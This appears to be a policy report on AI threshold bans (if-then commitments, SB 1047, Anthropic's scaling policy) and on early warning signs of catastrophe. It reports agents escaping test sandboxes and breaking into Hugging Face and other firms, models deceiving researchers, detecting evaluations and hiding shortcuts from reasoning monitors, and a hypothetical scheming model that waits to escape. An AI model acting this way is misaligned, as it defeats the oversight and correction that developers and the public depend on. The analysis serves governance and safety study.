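A threshold ban needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a required action, a party who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a penalty. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Such rules are called if-then commitments because they take the form "if a model has this ability, then these safeguards must be in place", and they require a delay if the safeguards are not ready.

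Evaluators need to measure a novice's chance of success with the model's help. The Carnegie paper's example is someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Nobody can test this directly, because it would mean making and releasing a weapon. Evaluators can instead run a human uplift test with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. A control group uses only search engines and textbooks.

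The paper mentions a chance of more than 10 percent as a possible threshold. Suppose that 6 of 40 volunteers with the model finish the tasks, against 1 of 40 without it. The success rate with the model is 15 percent, but in so small a trial the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 percent. A rule based on the best estimate would stop the model, while a rule that requires statistical proof of danger would allow it. Whoever writes the ban therefore has to decide whether to stop a model when the evidence doesn't settle whether it crosses the threshold. One solution is to leave a margin and act at 5 percent, so that both rules would stop this model.

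The developer must first add safeguards, and must stop only if they fall short. The safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice out of the model, and must make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain its weights. A developer that cannot achieve both must not release the model or even store it, so in practice it would probably have to pause development as the model approached the threshold. For a model with public weights, the rule could amount to a ban on publication, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

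Under a company's own policy, its executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the only penalty for breaking the policy is a damaged reputation. A law could give the decision to an agency or an outside auditor and add fines. The Carnegie Endowment paper treated the voluntary version as a prototype. It expected that companies would experiment, standards and audits would follow, and regulation might be possible after about two years. It did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run.

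### From company frameworks to SB 1047

Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* credits the idea to the UK government, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI's framework rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

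These frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The two American laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but do not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have gone further. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million and contained all five parts of a threshold ban.

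| Part | SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The risk that a model causes or materially enables a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Threshold | An "unreasonable" risk |
| Required action | No release, and no use except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance |
| Who decides | The developer first, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
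| Penalty | Court orders and, for violations that cause harm or imminently threaten public safety, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations |

If that computing power had cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. Before training began, the developer also had to secure the model against theft, write a testing procedure and be able to shut the model down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

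In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to select models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

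Newsom's criticism applies to only one of the bill's two thresholds. The number of operations determined which developers had to check their models, while the ban depended on the risk they found. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number of operations, the measure he had called misleading, but has no ban, no shutdown requirement and no outside audits. In his defence, a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers only paperwork.

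After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the bill would have covered the incident. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own or its controls critically failed, even during an evaluation, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But the bill's ban exempted reasonable evaluation, so it would not have stopped the test in which the break-in began. It is impossible to know whether the required security measures would have contained the agents.

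### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The May 2025 version let the company deploy or store a model only if it was far enough from the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were running.

The thresholds did change what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, including automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, although its tests had not settled whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) credits the framework with driving this work, though a company is not a neutral judge of its own policy. Some competitors have since built similar filters. The pause never took effect, because Anthropic could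 add these safeguards at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, partly because test results did not establish how dangerous its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security standard alone, since a RAND report had called that standard "currently not possible".

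The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

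The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair account of the policy's text, but it also explains why outsiders could not rely on the policy. Anthropic changed the rule before its models reached the levels at which it might have had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge.

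Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor near its level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own protections were as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

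### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their gains multiply to ninefold in an ordinary year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

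In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the outcome depends on how the deciding party treats uncertainty.

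METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. On 10 November, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

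Counting expectations has a clear advantage because a trend in test scores appears only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

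Meeting the threshold did not make Anthropic stop anything. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy for this stage is to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats, fund ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and submit its risk reports to outside review. These measures could well reveal a problem, but none requires the company to slow down. The policy also describes stronger protections for the whole industry, such as security that can keep out teams backed by leading states, but Anthropic declines to commit to these protections on its own.

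The old pledge might not have forced a pause in November either. It applied to particular models, and Anthropic did not consider its newest one, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The pledge would make a difference once a later model met it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had urged the industry in September, during METR's assessment, to improve capabilities more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as ruling out slowing down alone.

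### A shelved model and weakened pledges

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

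This is the best evidence that a voluntary standard can stop a commercial product. The required action was narrow, however. OpenAI gave up a release but kept developing models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The standard also concerned how the model behaved, whereas most if-then commitments concern what a model can do. A well-behaved model with the same abilities would presumably have passed. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case does not show what the company would do if withholding a model cost it much more.

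The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in the finding, but Anthropic's own documents confirm what it found about Anthropic. A threshold ban is meant to make companies stop, but these thresholds led them to revise their promises instead.

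Governments can also stop a model without an agreed threshold. According to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts this order with a governed pause, which would apply to the next model before its release and follow a rule the developer had already accepted. An improvised order can be quick, but developers cannot prepare for it, and the public cannot tell when officials will use the power again.

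### Proposals for outright bans

Governments could set the thresholds themselves if companies revise theirs before they take effect. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories argue that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively while developers give them more autonomy, and that meaningful human control will become harder. The organisers' suggestions include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human control. The nuclear ban would restrict a use, as the bans in Article 5 do, but enforcing the ban on self-copying would require testing whether systems have that ability.

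The superintelligence statement of October 2025 would forbid development immediately. Its signatories fear harms ranging from the loss of people's economic role and freedoms to human extinction. The ban would end only with scientific agreement and public support. Inconclusive tests would therefore keep it in force, but they might prevent a ban triggered by a danger threshold from ever starting.

Calls to slow AI development multiplied after the break-in at Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a slowdown. Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, joined other lawmakers in a similar call on 3 September. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and asked for a pause. A slowdown would leave development legal but give safety work more time to catch up.

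*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues for pausing now, based on the thresholds people would have set in 2020. It suggests that these would have included deceptive behaviour, or a model pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, so the paper argues that companies should act as if they had made the commitment. The argument is a good warning about how standards drift. But models crossed these thresholds without causing a catastrophe, which may mean that the thresholds were too cautious, or only that the models were still too weak to do much damage.

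### Definition, verification and rival states

A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before superintelligence exists, so inspectors would need to measure something else, such as computing power or an earlier ability. Newsom's objection also applies here, because any substitute will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Experts cannot yet agree on where to draw the line. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change. Supporters of a ban can answer that lawmakers may choose a cautious line without consensus, if they accept that it will block some safe and useful models.

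Some critics think it is too early to set any threshold. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* replies that progress can come in leaps, and that after another breakthrough a single training run of a few months might produce AI with human-level general abilities. The proposed treaty is an international ban that would take effect when tests found specified dangerous abilities. Drafting such a treaty early has little downside, because nothing has to stop until then. One reader of *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which makes the same proposal, objected that this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

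The treaty's supporters expect the most powerful states to check on each other out of self-interest once they have signed. The same reader asked how they would do it. A partial answer is that training the largest models takes big computing clusters, which are hard to hide. A government could impose duties like those in SB 1047 on domestic companies that rent out such clusters, and a treaty could add foreign inspectors. But inspectors who find a cluster running still have to establish what it is training. Their task will also become harder if dangerous abilities get cheaper to produce, as the Carnegie Endowment paper predicts.

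The same paper acknowledges that incomplete enforcement could disadvantage responsible developers. For early voluntary commitments, it proposes an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if someone who does not comply is close to building a more capable model. If every developer has such a clause, a single holdout can release them all from their commitments. Wiener, who has not called for a full pause, sees a related difficulty in the many open models, often from overseas, that anyone can already download and modify.

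His point is strong against a rule meant to withdraw abilities that are already available, but weaker against a ban on training the next, more capable generation, which nobody can download yet. A national ban could still slow the developers it covers, but developers elsewhere might take the lead. Whether the ban would improve safety depends on how far behind those other developers are and how careful they would be. An international ban would avoid this trade-off only if each state could verify that its rivals had stopped too.

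## Warning signs of catastrophe: what could be seen in advance

Threshold bans and incident reporting both depend on someone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold or that an incident has occurred. To prevent a catastrophe, both approaches therefore need warning signs that people can observe early enough to act. Many of these signs are visible before a model's release, but usually only to its developer, and several are becoming harder to see as models improve.

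### Four kinds of precursor

| Precursor | Example | Who can see it first | Does it show before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Novices get much further towards making a pathogen with a model's help | The developer and any outside evaluators it admits | Usually, if someone runs the right test |
| Tendency to act against instructions | A model deceives its developer or exceeds its assigned task | The same people, and staff who use the model | Partly, because a model may behave differently in tests |
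| Near miss in use | An agent breaks into a company's network but does no lasting damage | The developer, its customer or the network's owner | Only if it happens during testing or internal use |
| Change outside the laboratory | Criminals start using models in attacks, or a freely available model catches up | Police, security companies and independent researchers | No, but it may show before the next model's release |

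A dangerous capability is usually the earliest of these signs, because a model must be able to cause a disaster before it can cause one. It is also the least specific, since most models with such an ability never do. The model's own tendencies matter most when no human intends harm. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR makes a similar division in its study of AI agents inside companies, asking what harmful actions agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

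Outsiders can observe the fourth kind of warning sign without a developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability, governments can therefore expect criminals to have a similar open-weight model within months, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

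### When smaller events come first

Whether smaller events are likely to precede a catastrophe depends on how often attempts fail and how often someone notices the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and someone notices a failed attempt with probability *d*. Unnoticed failures don't affect whether a noticed failure or a success comes first, so the chance that a noticed failure comes before the first success is (1 − *q*)*d* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

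| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a warning if people notice half of failures | Chance of a warning if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% |

Incompetent attackers and weak models therefore tend to reveal themselves, and warnings become rarer as attackers and models improve. The formula assumes repeated attempts with the same chance of success each time. An attacker or model that waits until success is likely and then tries only once may give no warning.

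Most amateurs who try to make a biological weapon will fail, but a failed attempt leaves little for anyone to notice. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, and although neighbours complained about the smell, scientists did not confirm that it was anthrax until years later. By then the sect had killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

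Harm from a contagious pathogen may also jump from almost nothing to a catastrophe. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, a single case leads to about 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, or 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until enough people change their behaviour or become immune. A slightly more contagious pathogen could therefore cause a pandemic without any medium-sized outbreak beforehand.

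For biological misuse, the most dependable warning is probably a capability test before release. According to techUK, a trade association, the UK institute has found that models know chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level, and that agents with tools are increasingly useful for biological design. These findings show that part of the danger exists, but not whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

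Smaller attacks are much more likely to precede a large cyberattack. Criminals attack often, and victims usually notice when their computers stop working. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited a flaw in Windows and disrupted British hospitals. Six weeks later the NotPetya attack exploited the same flaw and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The exception would be an attack in which someone, most likely a state, quietly gained access to many power companies and used it all at once during a war. Intelligence agencies might detect the preparations, but a system for reporting harm would not, because no harm would have occurred yet.

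Advance warning of loss of control depends on models misbehaving before they are good at it. So far they have. Agents broke out of several tests in 2026, and people discovered it.

A catastrophe could also come without smaller events before it. Suppose that a company trains a model whose aims conflict with the company's and uses it only internally. The model can recognise that an attempt to escape control would fail, so it behaves well in every test and task. The company sees a perfect record and lets the model run its research computers. The model makes its first attempt only when it expects to succeed. Nobody has observed such a model, and current agents are clumsy, which is some evidence that none exists today. But a developer that penalised every visible act of misbehaviour might remove the clumsy attempts without changing the aims behind them.

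Given such differences, Qiao and colleagues sensibly recommend responding quickly to frequent harms and continuing to monitor slow ones. Where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down.

### What capability tests can measure

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. People therefore have to attempt many of the tasks first. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

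One reason is cost. If an evaluator wants two skilled people to attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, it has to pay for 3,200 hours of work (2 × 50 × 32). Within months, a new model might be able to complete most of the tasks, and the evaluator would need longer ones.

A computer can check whether a program works but not whether a research idea is good. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is moderately reassuring, because fully automated research would need good judgement as well as good code. But the results cover public models, and expert review is slower and harder to repeat than an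 automatic check.

A test result also applies only to the set-up that evaluators tried. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A model that fails a capability test before release could pass it a few months later, after a customer has connected it to better software.

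Evaluators can also miss an ability because nobody has thought of a test for it. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. People learned this only later, because no test for it existed when the model came out.

### Models that suspect a test

Another problem with testing a model's tendencies is that the model may recognise the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK institute AISI, reports tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

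The figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the model also suspects a test in its ordinary work. If it did so 95 percent of the time, its suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from ordinary work, but if it did so only 5 percent of the time, good behaviour in the test would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, although the UK institute found that models sometimes do behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

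OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents look for misbehaviour. Records of real work are much less artificial than tests, but outsiders cannot see them without the company's cooperation.

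Developers often monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In October 2026, Google described a case in which this evidence became misleading (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

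Cheng quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. The run was small, and none of Google's products used the resulting model. Over the course of training, the model used words related to cheating 61 percent less often, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

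In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest while it was getting worse. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy preserves a useful source of evidence as long as every developer does the same.

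*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to catch a model doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than the UK institute had anticipated in May. For example, models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could do this with problems that take longer than about 6 minutes.

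The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are getting safer at the same time. They may be, but the same trend makes their safety harder to check.

### Who is allowed to look

Some warning signs appear only in models that companies keep for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Including the internal models reveals a lasting acceleration. Governments that followed only released products would probably have noticed the acceleration later.

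Anthropic gave METR access to information about training, such as how much computing power it used for each purpose, as well as test scores for internal models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Under this arrangement, METR published its main conclusions about risk without most of the evidence behind them.

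Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion, but readers cannot check this.

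Anthropic says it redacted the evidence because publishing it could help other developers go faster. This is a stronger reason than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because faster research elsewhere could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Officials could read the full evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

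Redactions mattered less in some earlier reviews. Sato, who took part in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and supplied more evidence on request. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared internal monitoring results and five passages missing from the public version. METR has therefore often seen more than it could publish. The conflict between disclosure and secrecy may grow as AI speeds up research, because the evidence that would best reveal the danger is also what competitors would most want.

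METR, a private evaluator, needs companies' consent to test their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access for its first Frontier Risk Report, and each could decide which of its own non-public evidence the report included. A private evaluator that published against a company's wishes might not get access again, whereas the EU AI Office can demand access by law.

Employees can see more than any visiting evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press. The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

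The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. We cannot tell from the public evidence who is right. A company needs to control sensitive information, some of which could help attackers, but an outside evaluation works badly if staff don't know what they may tell the evaluator.

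### Warnings that evaluators published early

Evaluators have found and published several warnings before any catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's own estimate in November supported that objection.

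The UK institute also anticipated a problem before it could measure it. In May 2026, the report behind AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how people could lose the ability to audit and monitor models and investigate incidents. By December, the institute had test results showing that some of this was happening.

Pre-release tests have also produced warnings. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in September 2026. That month, OpenAI's internal tests revealed enough misbehaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra that the company shelved it. These cases are good evidence that evaluators can detect bad tendencies in current models, at least when the models do not hide them well.

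The public has learned of near misses less reliably. The UK institute, AISI, disclosed that its test agents had acted against real people, and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how the tests were designed. By 1 October it could resume most of this work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

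Two companies' near misses in May 2026 became public in different ways. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test. Schoon (2026) reports in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* that Google confirmed this in September, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, and independent researchers discovered it much later, according to O'Keefe and Winter (2026) in *Suspicious Minds*.

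Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind AI capabilities. The two incidents in May only partly support this, because the agents left enough evidence for others to reconstruct what had happened. Both took place about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public learned of them only afterwards, through journalists and outside researchers.

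## Two events of 2026 that tested both approaches

In January 2026, governments in several parts of the world tried to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after weeks of warning signs inside OpenAI. The problem with Grok was publicly visible, so officials mainly needed a law that let them act. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known of the danger from its agents before the break-in, and no law clearly required the company to report it.

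### Grok's sexual images

Grok's developer, xAI, also owned the social network X, where users could ask Grok to edit a picture by replying to a post. As early as May 2025, journalists reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In August 2025 xAI released a video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter found that it made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. At the end of December, X made it easier to edit any image on the network. Users made many more requests to undress women, and sometimes children, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

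The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate edited photographs of real people from other images, so it cannot be used to count victims. But officials could tell that something was wrong without a precise figure or an incident report from X.

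| Government | What it did in January 2026 | What the law allowed | How X responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Asked X in the middle of the month to improve its safeguards and answer written questions | Requests and advice, with no penalty for refusing | Had just announced a worldwide restriction |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Blocking | Described new safeguards in a letter, and regained access on 1 February, on conditions |
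| Malaysia | Sent notices on 3 and 8 January, then blocked Grok on 11 January | Blocking | At first relied on users to report images, then added safeguards and regained access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok in the middle of the month | Blocking | Agreed to remove image-editing tools there, and regained access on 21 January |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue and, with a court's approval, blocking | Relied on its worldwide restriction |
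| European Union | Ordered X to keep documents on 8 January and opened an investigation on 26 January | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Relied on its worldwide restriction |

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, and people could still make images for free in Grok's separate app. On 14 January, about three weeks after the flood of images began, X announced that it would stop all users from having Grok edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then two countries had blocked Grok, the British regulator had opened its investigation, and California's attorney general had announced another. Nobody outside the company can say which of these most influenced X's decision.

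Japan's request probably mattered least, because the minister responsible for AI announced it two days after the restriction. She said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. However, the AI Promotion Act gave the government no power to punish X for refusing. A separate Japanese law requires large platforms to respond promptly when victims ask them to remove posts, but it deals with one image at a time, after publication.

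The Southeast Asian governments acted faster and had more leverage, since X had to offer something to regain access. Their blocks relied on general powers over online services, so officials did not have to wait for a law on AI. But the blocks also cut off harmless uses of Grok, and people could get round them with ordinary tools for avoiding internet restrictions.

British and European officials could impose large fines, but only after establishing that X had broken the law. Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate X as a platform, but the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images. In 2025, Britain's parliament had also made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal had begun.

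X reduced the public display of sexualised images much more than Grok's ability to make them. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the restriction, using photographs of themselves and colleagues and often telling it that the person had not consented. In mid-January, 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) produced sexualised images, and late in the month 29 of 43 (67 percent) did. With so few prompts, the fall could easily be due to chance. Grok's public account on X had meanwhile stopped posting such images in large numbers.

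The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the flood began and nineteen months after journalists first described the practice. That was too late to help the victims of January, but the ban covers AI systems that earlier laws reached only indirectly. The European Commission's investigation of X, for example, concerns the duties of a large platform, while the ban also applies to an app with no social network attached.

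Whether the ban covers a general chatbot such as Grok will probably depend on the chatbot's safeguards. The version that the European Parliament approved in March 2026 exempted systems with effective measures to prevent such images. An authority would need tests like those Reuters ran to show that a company's measures do not work, so even this ban depends on monitoring.

### Warning signs inside OpenAI

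The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It tried to contain the agents in an environment with no open route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the first signs to a training run two months before the break-in.

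| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to get past the block on internet access and failed | The public learned of the early signs in August |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages on an improvised message board | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
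| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | It had made repairs over the previous two days |
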